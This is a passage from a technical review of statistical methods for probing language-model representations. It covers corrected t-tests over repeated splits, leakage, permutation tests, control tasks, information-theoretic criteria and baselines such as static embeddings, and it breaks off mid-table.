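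The harm would be smaller than those averages suggest, because the directions that matter most for the score have higher variance than most. The variance along bge's learned score direction is 0.0179, which would correspond to a d² of about 9 and a share of 90 per cent. For Qwen2.5 the share would be about 82 per cent. Still, Qwen2.5 has the smallest total variance of the five representations and the largest nonlinear gain, 0.041 in R², a pattern that an overly strong ridge penalty would produce. Five representations are too few to tell whether the penalty is the cause, but refitting the ridge probes with a tuned λ would take minutes.

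## Splitting the data and averaging over repeats

A nonlinear gain of 0.02 to 0.04, like those in Zhao's study, is no larger than the random error of a score from a single test set. If a probe has a 0.75 chance of classifying each of 127 test sentences correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 127), or about 0.04. Another 127 sentences from the same source could easily give an accuracy of 0.71 or 0.79. An R² of 0.75 on 127 sentences has about the same standard error if the prediction errors are roughly normal.

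### What repeated splits average out

With repeated random splits, the experimenter draws a new test set each time, trains the probe on the remaining sentences, and then averages the scores across splits. With k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter divides the data into k equal parts and tests on each part in turn, training on the others, so every sentence is tested exactly once. Five folds give the same 80/20 proportions as Zhao's 30 random splits. Random splits cover the data less evenly. A sentence appears in 6 of the 30 test sets on average, and about one sentence in 800 appears in none. Experimenters can stratify either kind of split so that each test set has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset.

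*Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two quantities that a test score could estimate. One is the error of a particular fitted model, and the other is the average error of the models that the same procedure would produce from fresh datasets of the same size. The second usually matters more in probing, because we want to learn about the representation, not one set of probe weights, and the mean score over splits is the natural estimate of it. Because each probe is trained on 509 of the 636 sentences, this mean slightly understates how well a probe trained on all of them would do.

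The standard deviation over splits estimates how much the score changes when the same 636 sentences are divided differently. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, compare the scores to draws from a hat that holds one score for every possible split of the dataset. More draws give a more precise estimate of that hat's mean, but no information about how much the hats for different datasets would differ.

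Scores from different splits are correlated because the splits share data. Two random training sets of 509 sentences have about 407 in common, and two test sets of 127 have about 25. Write σ² for the variance of the score from one split, ρ for the correlation between the scores from two splits, and J for the number of splits. The variance of the mean score is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

Adding splits shrinks the second term but does not change σ²ρ. For the probe with an accuracy of 0.75, σ is 0.038, and a plausible value for ρ is 0.2. The mean over 30 splits then has a standard error of 0.018, and infinitely many splits would reduce it only to 0.017. An accuracy of 0.75 on 636 independent test sentences also has a standard error of 0.017, so repeated splitting gives about the same precision as testing every sentence in the dataset once.

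The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation over splits by √J. Here that standard deviation would be about 0.034, and dividing it by √30 gives 0.006, a third of the correct value.

### The corrected resampled t-test

The expected variance of the scores over splits, s², is σ²(1 − ρ). Multiplying s² by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) would therefore give an unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean, if ρ were known. Nadeau and Bengio prove that the scores alone cannot supply such an estimate in general. They replace ρ with the share of the data in the test set, which is its correct value if the error on an example depends only on the example and not on which training set the probe saw. With n₁ training examples and n₂ test examples, ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁, and the test statistic for a mean gain d̄ is

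t = d̄ / (s √(1/J + n₂/n₁))

where s is now the standard deviation of the gains over splits. The experimenter compares t with Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose an MLP probe beats a linear probe by 0.03 on average over 20 splits at 80/20, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across splits. The uncorrected standard error is 0.03/√20 = 0.0067, which gives t = 4.5 and a p-value of about 0.0003. The correction replaces 1/J with 1/J + n₂/n₁, which is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. The standard error becomes 0.03 × √0.30 = 0.0164, which gives t = 1.8, a p-value of about 0.08 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.064. With 100 splits and the same mean and standard deviation, the uncorrected t would be 10, while the corrected t would still be below 2. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, has a similar example with 50 splits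 at 90/10, in which the correction lowers t from 4.42 to 1.73.

With Zhao's 30 splits at 80/20, a gain of 0.025 in R² is significant at the 5 per cent level under the corrected test only if the standard deviation of the gains is below 0.023. Under the uncorrected test, the limit is 0.067.

In simulations, the correction removes most of the false positives. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) reports how often various tests find a difference where none exists, on synthetic and real data. At the 5 per cent level, the uncorrected t-test over repeated random splits did so in 25 to 48 per cent of cases, and the corrected test in at most 7.5 per cent. Nadeau and Bengio found in the shorter conference version of their paper that using more than 15 splits did little to help the test detect real differences.

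The weak point is the value assumed for ρ. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations with a tenth of the data in the test set, the correlation for differences between two algorithms was between about 0.05 and 0.12, close to the assumed 0.10. They expect the approximation to hold for algorithms whose predictions change little from one training set to another, such as parametric models that are not too complex for the amount of data. A well-penalized ridge probe fits that description, but an MLP probe with 107,143 parameters, trained on 509 sentences, may not.

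*Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* gives a formula for the consequences of a wrong ρ.

This 2026 paper concerns a different family of tests, but the formula assumes only equal variances and equal correlations. Applied to the example with 20 splits, it gives a t of 2.5 if the true correlation is 0.1 and 1.2 if it is 0.4, so whether the same gain looks significant depends on a correlation that nobody can measure from one dataset. For the paper's own tests, the correction overstates the variance with few folds and understates it with many. No such correction helps if the distribution of the mean is far from normal.

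Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues list the corrected test among the methods without a theoretical guarantee, so its main support is empirical. According to *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), Bouckaert and Frank compared popular tests in 2004 and recommended using the corrected test with repeated k-fold cross-validation because its results replicated best. A corrected t of 1.8 is therefore good reason to distrust a claimed gain, but the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 means very little.

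### Comparing two probes on the same splits

The test above assumes a paired comparison, in which both probes train and test on the same sentences in every split. Some test sets are easier than others, and pairing removes that variation from the gain. If each probe's score has a standard deviation of 0.04 over splits and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the gain is 0.025. With separate splits for each probe, it would be 0.057. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), which compares image encoders on tissue slides, checked that the test slides were identical for all encoders in every fold before applying the corrected test.

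Pairing cannot remove the variation from an MLP probe's random seed, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that the formal methods for confidence intervals do not account for this source of uncertainty.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses McNemar's test to compare two classifiers on a single test set. The test counts only the examples that exactly one probe classifies correctly. Suppose that logistic regression classifies 95 of 127 sentences correctly and an MLP probe classifies 99. If only the MLP is right on 10 sentences and only logistic regression is right on 6, the statistic is (10 − 6)²/(10 + 6) = 1, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. If the probes disagreed at the same rate on a larger test set, an experimenter would need roughly 1,000 sentences for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gain in accuracy, the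 power that Zhu and colleagues recommend.

McNemar's test compares two probes that are already fitted, so it gives little information about how the comparison would come out with another training set. Pooling the predictions from 30 random splits doesn't solve this, because it counts the same sentences several times as if they were new.

### Choosing a layer or a seed

Picking the best layer by its test score inflates that score. Suppose 25 layers each have a true accuracy of 0.75 and are all scored on the same 127 test sentences. If their errors were independent and normal, the largest would average almost two standard deviations above zero, and the best layer would score about 0.83. In practice the errors are correlated, because the layers are tested on the same sentences and neighbouring layers have similar representations. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected inflation falls from 0.076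 to 0.034. Averaging over 30 splits lowers it to about 0.016, which is still more than half of a typical nonlinear gain in Zhao's study.

Seeds have the same effect on a smaller scale. If an MLP probe's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of five seeds will be about 0.012 too high. Ridge regression has no seeds to choose from, so the nonlinear gain is overstated by the same amount.

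The experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data in each split, as with the ridge penalty. The chosen layer may differ between splits, and the mean score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. An alternative that requires less computation is to set some sentences aside at the start, choose the layer on those, and exclude them from all later training and testing.

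The selection bias matters only when the leading layers have close scores. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed 49 representations of speech from Gemma-4-12B. The R² for voice pitch rose from −0.02 at the embedding layer to 0.93 at layer 4, a difference that selection could not produce. For close cases, they report the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak and the range of layers that reach at least 95 per cent of the peak score.

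### Leakage and splits by group

Random splitting assumes that the examples are independent. If a dataset contains pairs of near-identical sentences, an 80/20 split puts the partner of a test sentence in the training set 80 per cent of the time. With groups of five paraphrases, at least one of the other four is there more than 99 per cent of the time. A probe can then score well because the test sentences resemble training sentences, even if it has learned nothing that carries over to dissimilar ones. This leakage probably helps an MLP probe more than a linear one, because an MLP can more easily fit small clusters of similar sentences.

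Shared templates, authors and topics cause subtler leakage. If most sentences beginning "I can't stop" belong to the lowest tier, a probe can learn to recognize those words instead of the state of mind. The remedy is to split the data by group, so that no template, author or topic appears on both sides.

The speech data of Rahul and colleagues show why this is necessary. Their 4,620 recordings yield 357,008 pieces of 40 milliseconds each, and a random split would put neighbouring pieces of the same word on both sides. They train and test on different speakers except when the task is to identify the speaker, because a probe could not name a person missing from its training data. The score on that task therefore applies only to known speakers. For similar reasons, a study of static embeddings, discussed below, holds out whole continents and historical periods.

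*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compares careless and strict procedures on data from people with Parkinson's disease. The differences were statistically significant for both leakage between recordings of the same person and feature selection using the test labels. To measure the uncertainty from leakage, the researchers resampled whole people instead of single recordings. Grouped data require this because a thousand recordings from 20 people provide much less independent evidence than recordings from a thousand people.

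### From one corpus of learner essays to another

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared random with grouped splits in their study of language learners' proficiency. Their 6,049 essays come from nine corpora in seven languages, with levels on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a standard scale for language ability. In the first condition, they held out a random 20 per cent of the essays, stratified by level. In the second, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth, taking each corpus in turn. They ran five types of probe on every fifth layer of their seven embedding models. For comparison, they trained a tree-based model using only three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

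The table gives quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over all models, layers and probe types for the embeddings:

| Predictor | Random split | Held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on embeddings | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' kappa falls by about 35 per cent (the paper reports 37.9), and their advantage over the surface features falls by more than two thirds. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned properties of the corpora, such as language, topic and task type, rather than a general representation of proficiency.

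The distribution of levels makes this plausible. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at A2 or B1, while 487 of the 488 essays in one English corpus are at B1 or above. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, the average level of each corpus accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in level across the whole dataset. A probe that recognised only the corpus could therefore predict some of the differences in level under a random split, but it would lose that advantage on a new corpus.

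Other causes probably contribute to the fall. Five of the languages each appear in only one corpus, so holding out that corpus also tests transfer to a new language. The corpora also define the levels differently. Some average three raters' scores, one converts crowdsourced rankings, and another uses the level of the learner's course, so even a perfect probe of proficiency would disagree with some labels. A single corpus also often has a narrower spread of levels than the mixture, which tends to lower kappa even when the errors stay the same size. The experiment is strong evidence that the random-split scores overstate how well the probes work on new corpora, but weaker evidence that the embeddings contain no general representation of proficiency.

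The nonlinear gain, the kappa of the MLP classifier minus that of logistic regression, also shrinks. The next table shows it averaged over layers, which avoids the bias from picking the best layer. The table again leaves out Gemma, and also Llama-8B, which has some of the same duplicated figures.

| Model | Gain, random split | Gain, held-out corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.015 | 0.015 |
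| Qwen3-8B | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| E5-Large | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.048 | 0.016 |

Averaged over layers and models, the nonlinear probe's gain over the linear probe is 0.042 with random splits and 0.022 with held-out corpora. Most of the drop comes from E5-Large and Mistral-7B. At the best layers, the gain is positive for all five models with random splits but negative for three of them with held-out corpora. These results don't show whether the average gain that remains on held-out corpora reflects a nonlinear encoding or a poorly tuned linear probe.

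## Shuffled labels, control tasks and the capacity of the probe

Even a careful split doesn't show how much of a score comes from the representation and how much from the probe. To find out, researchers randomize the labels in two easily confused ways. A permutation test shuffles the labels among the examples to show what the probe would score if the representation and label were unrelated. A control task assigns each word a random label, the same at every occurrence, to show how well the probe can memorize.

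### The permutation test

For a probe scored over repeated splits, the test goes as follows:

1. Compute the score on the real labels, for example the mean R² over 30 splits.
2. Shuffle the labels among the sentences, leaving the representations in place.
3. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, including the choice of λ, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, often 999.
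5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. If there are k of them among B shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

The added ones count the real labels as one more arrangement. If the labels had nothing to do with the representations, the real arrangement would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest among itself and 999 shuffles. So 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001, however good the probe is. If 19 of them score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is 0.02. Zhao's 200 shuffles could not have given a p-value below 1/201 (about 0.005).

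This minimum matters when an experimenter runs many tests. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran permutation tests on twelve tasks per model and divided the 5 per cent threshold by 12, which gives 0.0042. No result could pass that threshold with 200 shuffles, and at least 239 are needed. Nadaf used 1,000, but defined the p-value as the plain share of shuffles that match the real score, without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. A score that no shuffle matches then gets a p-value of 0, which is too low because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible shuffles.

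A small p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that representation and label are unrelated. It is a poor measure of how strong the relation is. On 636 sentences, an R² of 0.10 would probably give the same p-value of 0.001 as an R² of 0.80.

Passing a permutation test also does not show that the probed model learned anything in training. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed a copy of the language model GPT-2 with its weights reset to random values. A logistic probe still predicted parts of speech with 38.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.6 per cent for always guessing the most common tag. A probe trained on shuffled tags would do no better than about 12.6 per cent, so the untrained network would easily pass a permutation test. It would pass because even random weights give different words different vectors, and a word's identity is a good predictor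 of its part of speech.

An experimenter can make the test stricter by restricting the shuffle. In the learner essays described above, the average level differs between corpora, so an embedding that identified only the corpus would pass an ordinary permutation test. Shuffling the levels only within each corpus would keep those differences in the shuffled data. A small p-value would then be evidence that the embedding carries information about level beyond which corpus an essay came from.

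### Control tasks and selectivity

Test scores on shuffled labels can't measure a probe's capacity to memorize, because memorizing can raise a test score only if something in the test set also occurred in training. With shuffled labels, a lookup table that has stored every training sentence scores at chance on new sentences, and so does a linear probe.

The control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) relies on words recurring. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, it assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it has that tag in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying each word from its vector and using the tag that word had in training. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is therefore the share of test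 words that also occur in the training set, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control tags.

Their representations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The probes trained on almost 40,000 sentences of news text. These are the results in per cent:

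| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The standard MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the control task's arbitrary tags, which a probe has to memorize. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLP's greater capacity may explain its small gain on the real tags. Its low selectivity shows that it had the capacity to do much of the real task by memorizing words, but doesn't prove that it did so. The linear probe also had a good deal of this capacity, since it reached 71.2 per cent on the arbitrary tags.

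Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, as did a suitable amount of weight decay. Dropout did not, although it was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time.

The case against the MLP was weaker on a second task, in which the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words with a function linear in each of their two vectors, was right 89.0 per cent of the time, and an MLP with one hidden layer was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The MLP did even better on the control task, at 93.0 per cent. But after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the best MLP was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8 per cent compared with 91.0. They concluded that a bilinear function could not extract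 some information about sentence structure, and that an MLP probe can be the right choice in such cases.

A control task needs a unit that recurs with the same random label, and whole sentences usually don't recur. In a dataset like Zhao's, giving each sentence a random tier would just be a permutation test, and every probe would score at chance on the test set. A closer equivalent would give the same random tier to all sentences with the same opening phrase. A probe that did well on this task would have the capacity to rely on such phrases.

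### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a weaker probe is a more trustworthy one. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between the label T and the representation R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before we see the representation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected softmax loss on new examples, measured in the same units, is never lower than H(T | R). H(T) minus that loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and the representation.

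If seven tiers are equally common, H(T) is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If a linear probe has an expected loss of 1.20 bits, the representation carries at least 1.61 bits about the tier. If an MLP probe has an expected loss of 1.10 bits, the representation carries at least 1.71 bits. Both bounds are correct, and the second is closer to the true amount. On this view, experimenters should use the best probe they can train, whether or not it is linear.

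"Best" here means the lowest loss, which need not go with the highest accuracy. Suppose one probe is right 80 per cent of the time, but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and spreads the rest evenly over the other six tiers. Its confident errors raise its loss to 2.51 bits, which leaves a bound of 0.30 bits. A second probe that is right 75 per cent of the time, gives its answers a probability of 0.75 and likewise spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 1.46 bits and a bound of 1.35 bits. Comparing accuracies, as in the table above, therefore does not show which probe has the tighter bound. The loss is also estimated on a finite test set, so the bound has sampling error.

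Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although knowing a language involves memorizing a lot about words. The control task also removes ambiguity by giving each word a single tag, whereas in real text a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

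They accept an awkward consequence of their own argument. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, an ideal reader could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This would be true whether the model was good, bad or random, so a perfect probe would tell us something about language and nothing about the representation.

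Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared each word's vector from the language model BERT with a baseline, a static embedding of the same word, which cannot contain more information about the word's part of speech. In English, probes on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech and probes on the static embeddings left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits for BERT. In Turkish, BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits and the static embeddings left 0.23, so the measured gain was negative, which is impossible for the true gain in information. With the available data, the probes had learned to extract the part of speech better from the static embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract the information, but they did not offer a way to measure this.

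### How close the two criteria are

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended part of each position. They split a probe's expected loss into three terms:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero for a perfect probe. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, a distinction Hewitt and Liang had drawn. If two probes are trained on the same representation, the first two terms are identical, so any difference in loss comes from the probes. If one type of probe is trained on two representations, the difference can come from the representations or from how well each probe has learned the task.

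Selectivity can also be computed from losses instead of accuracies, by subtracting the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. Zhu and Rudzicz show that this equals the mutual information plus a constant and the difference between two KL terms. The criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, which compares the loss on a degraded representation with the loss on the real one, has an error of the same form. If the randomization is ideal, the two criteria differ only by terms that depend on the distribution of the labels and how they are randomized.

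Under ideal randomization, the control labels are independent of the representation, or the degraded representation is independent of the real labels. Neither condition holds for the controls as first used. The control labels depend on the representation because a word's vector largely identifies the word, and the word determines its control tag. The degraded representation is a static embedding, which still contains most of the information about the part of speech. The derivation is sound for fully random controls, but it doesn't show that Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores are interchangeable with the gains of Pimentel and colleagues.

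The experimental support is also weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity, measured by accuracy, and by information gain, measured by cross-entropy. The rank correlations between the two were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They call the results highly consistent because the correlation was about as low when they measured the same criterion once by accuracy and once by cross-entropy. This suggests that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy matters at least as much as the choice between the two controls.

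### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang introduced selectivity to put a score in the context of the probe's capacity, but the representation affects it too. Li and colleagues tested this by running the same part-of-speech control task on the trained GPT-2 and on the copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended on the probe alone, it would have stayed the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

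| Probe | Network | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Logistic | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| MLP | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| MLP | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |

The MLP's control accuracy is 24 points higher on the trained network, even though nothing in the training of GPT-2 could have taught it the random tags. The likely reason is that the probe can recognize words more easily from the trained vectors. (The gap between the two probes is not purely one of capacity, because the MLP read a mixture of layers and the logistic probe only the last.)

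Control accuracy also depends on the representation in Hewitt and Liang's results. Their linear probe tagged slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 vs 96.6 per cent), but its control accuracy was also higher on the first (71.2 vs 65.2 per cent). They suggested that the first layer may have done better only because it makes word identity easier to read. Control accuracy was higher still, at 75.7 per cent, on untrained context layers placed above ELMo's trained word vectors. Training therefore lowered control accuracy in ELMo, whereas it raised it in GPT-2, perhaps because the untrained version of ELMo still had trained word vectors and the random GPT-2 had none.

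We can therefore learn about the capacity of two probes by comparing their selectivity on the same representation, but a difference in selectivity between two representations may only reflect how clearly each encodes word identity.

The two sides disagree mostly because they are asking different questions. Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information is present, which the strongest probe estimates best. Hewitt and Liang's preference for selective probes suits the question of how easily the information can be read, where the limits on the probe are part of what "easily" means. A linear probe's R² of 0.75 measures how well the information can be read linearly, but gives only a lower bound on how much is present. An MLP probe's R² of 0.78 would raise that bound without making the linear figure wrong.

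### A random-label control for object colour

Nadaf's study shows why a high score needs a control even with a strong probe and unseen test inputs. It concerns function vectors, directions computed from a language model's activations on worked examples of a task. Adding one to the activations can make the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf asked whether the right answer was already decodable from the activations in cases where this steering worked.

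He trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units on twelve tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input appeared in eight differently worded prompts, and all eight were in the same set, either training or test. The score was the share of test prompts for which the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked tokens. For the control, he gave each input a random label from the same task and used that label in all eight prompts.

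On the task of naming an object's colour, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88. The random-label control scored higher than the real probe on every model, between 0.88 and 0.99. Nadaf had decided to count an answer as decodable only if selectivity was at least 0.05, and so rejected all six results.

Memorization cannot explain the control's higher score, because the test objects never appeared in training. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that includes the common ones in its ten predictions will nearly always be right, whatever the object. In this experiment the control measures the score achievable from label frequencies alone, which makes it closer to a single shuffle in a permutation test than to Hewitt and Liang's control task.

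The result removes the evidence that colour is decodable, but it is weak evidence that colour is absent. When ten guesses cover every colour, a probe that decoded each object's colour could hardly score higher than one that decoded none. Scoring only the probe's first guess would have been a better test. The test set also had only 17 objects, a fifth of the 85, so each object changed the score by almost 0.06, and the control beat the probe by only one or two objects. Allowing ten guesses is less of a problem for tasks with more possible answers. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the probe for one version of Gemma-2 scored 0.91 and its control only 0.35.

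### Probe families that don't depend on the coordinates

Control tasks measure a probe's capacity after the experimenter has chosen the probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, instead derive the choice of probe from the principle that a conclusion about what a representation contains should not depend on its coordinates, because these are partly arbitrary.

The changes they consider are affine, meaning that each multiplies the vector by an invertible matrix and adds a constant vector. This can rotate, stretch, mix and shift the coordinates without losing information. Suppose the label equals h₁ and a probe may use only one coordinate. The probe succeeds when the coordinates are h₁ and h₂, but fails when they are u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂, because the label is then (u + v)/2, which needs both coordinates. An unrestricted linear probe succeeds in both cases.

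Their theorem identifies every family of probes that is unaffected by such changes, under these assumptions:

- Each probe is a continuous function of the representation.
- Adding two probes in the family, or multiplying one by a number, gives another probe in the family.
- The family is finite-dimensional, so every probe in it is a weighted sum of one finite list of functions.
- After any affine change of coordinates, the family contains the same functions as before.

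The only families that meet these conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the trivial family that contains only zero. Degree 1 gives the linear probes. Degree 2 adds squares and products of two coordinates. One such product, h₁h₂, is enough for the earlier example, where the label is "yes" when two coordinates agree.

A case with one coordinate shows why functions other than polynomials fail. Shifting x² gives (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, which is still a weighted sum of 1, x and x². But shifting |x| gives |x − 1|, |x − 2| and so on. Each has its corner in a different place, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and no finite list of functions is long enough. Shifting sin x or cos x gives a weighted sum of the two, but stretching sin x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

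The theorem does not rule out MLP probes. An affine change of coordinates doesn't affect the family of MLPs with 64 hidden units, because the first layer can absorb the change. But this family isn't closed under addition, since the sum of two such probes generally needs 128 hidden units. The restriction to polynomials applies only to families that are closed under addition, so an experimenter who doesn't need that property can use a coordinate-independent family that isn't made up of polynomials.

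A finite-dimensional probe can still be large. For a representation with 768 coordinates, a full quadratic probe has 296,065 coefficients per output, more than the 107,143 parameters of the MLP tier probe described earlier. Lee and Kondor mostly use a compressed form of quadratic probe, and its measured gains over linear probes are relevant to the nonlinear gain discussed below.

The theorem also concerns which functions a family contains, not how an experimenter fits them. A change of coordinates leaves the family of linear probes the same, but it can change the ridge penalty.

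The case for affine changes in particular rests on a result about a network's last layer. Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, an affine map connects their final representations, provided those representations and the output weights use all available dimensions. They acknowledge that other kinds of change may be relevant in deeper layers. The argument is weaker still for sentence-embedding models, such as four of Zhao's five, because people compare those vectors by distance or angle, and a general affine change alters both.

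## Comparing the score with simpler predictors

Shuffled labels show what a probe would score by chance, and a control task shows how well it can memorize. An experimenter still has to check whether a much simpler description of the text predicts the label almost as well. If the probe scores higher than this simpler predictor, only the difference can count as evidence for something the simpler predictor lacks.

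*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in language models, shows how far apart chance and a serious floor can be. Its probes assigned descriptions to ten emotions. All the methods used the same division into training and test data, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 54.6 |
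| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-11 probe scores 53.6 points above chance. Logistic regression on word counts, which uses no language model, scores 44.6 points above chance, so the probe does 9.0 points better than this baseline.

### Floors from weakest to strongest

The weakest baseline uses only the labels and always predicts the largest class or the mean. A slightly stronger one uses only sentence length, which often correlates with the labels. In the learner essays described above, three measures of length alone predicted proficiency moderately well. If an annotator's reflective sentences are longer than the despairing ones, length alone will account for part of the score.

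Word counts contain more information. They are usually weighted with TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, compares its probes with four text-only predictors on the same eight folds. Three are logistic regressions, one on single words, one on single words plus adjacent pairs, and one on sequences of three to five characters. The fourth uses only the number of characters. The best predictor, the one on character sequences, serves as the floor. Picking the best by test score makes a floor slightly too high, which is the safer error when claiming that the probe beats it.

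Static embeddings add information from outside the dataset. A word-count predictor treats "grief" and "sorrow" as unrelated, so the weight it learns for "grief" doesn't help with a sentence that uses "sorrow" instead. The two words have similar static embeddings because they appear near similar words in billions of words of other text. The experimenter can average the embeddings of a sentence's words into one vector, which ignores word order and context, and fit the usual ridge probe to it.

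An untrained network, like the random copy of GPT-2 described above, can also serve as a baseline. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used this baseline for a network trained to generate molecules. On 32,054 molecules, linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the gap for every other property was at most 0.036. Training had changed the network, since only the trained version could generate high-reward molecules. The paper concludes that these probes are insensitive to what training achieved and that their scores are not evidence that the network learned chemistry.

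*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely test findings against randomly initialized networks. It also suggests narrower comparisons, such as reinitializing a single block or probing a partly trained checkpoint. But for pooled sentence vectors, an untrained network may add little information beyond word counts, because the average of random word vectors is a random projection of those counts.

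The last comparison is with a group-mean oracle, which is given only each item's true group, such as the country of a place, and predicts that group's mean. It shows the R² a probe could get by only sorting items into groups. It isn't a strict floor, because the probe has to infer the group from the representation.

This order is only a rough guide. In the emotion study, a probe on token embeddings did no better than word counts, so if a study reports only one baseline, that baseline may be a weak one.

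### Static embeddings on places and dates

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes on the Llama-2 language models could predict a place's coordinates and a historical figure's year of death from their names. They described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static embeddings in place of the activations. He kept the original split of 39,585 places and 37,539 figures and used ridge regression, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done after finding that nonlinear probes added little.

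Probes on three sets of static embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, using the average of the word vectors in each name. Barenholtz's own probes on Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, close to the published values. The next table covers the held-out items that have a GloVe vector. Its last column gives the correlation between predicted and true coordinates within countries, after subtracting each country's mean from both.

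| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
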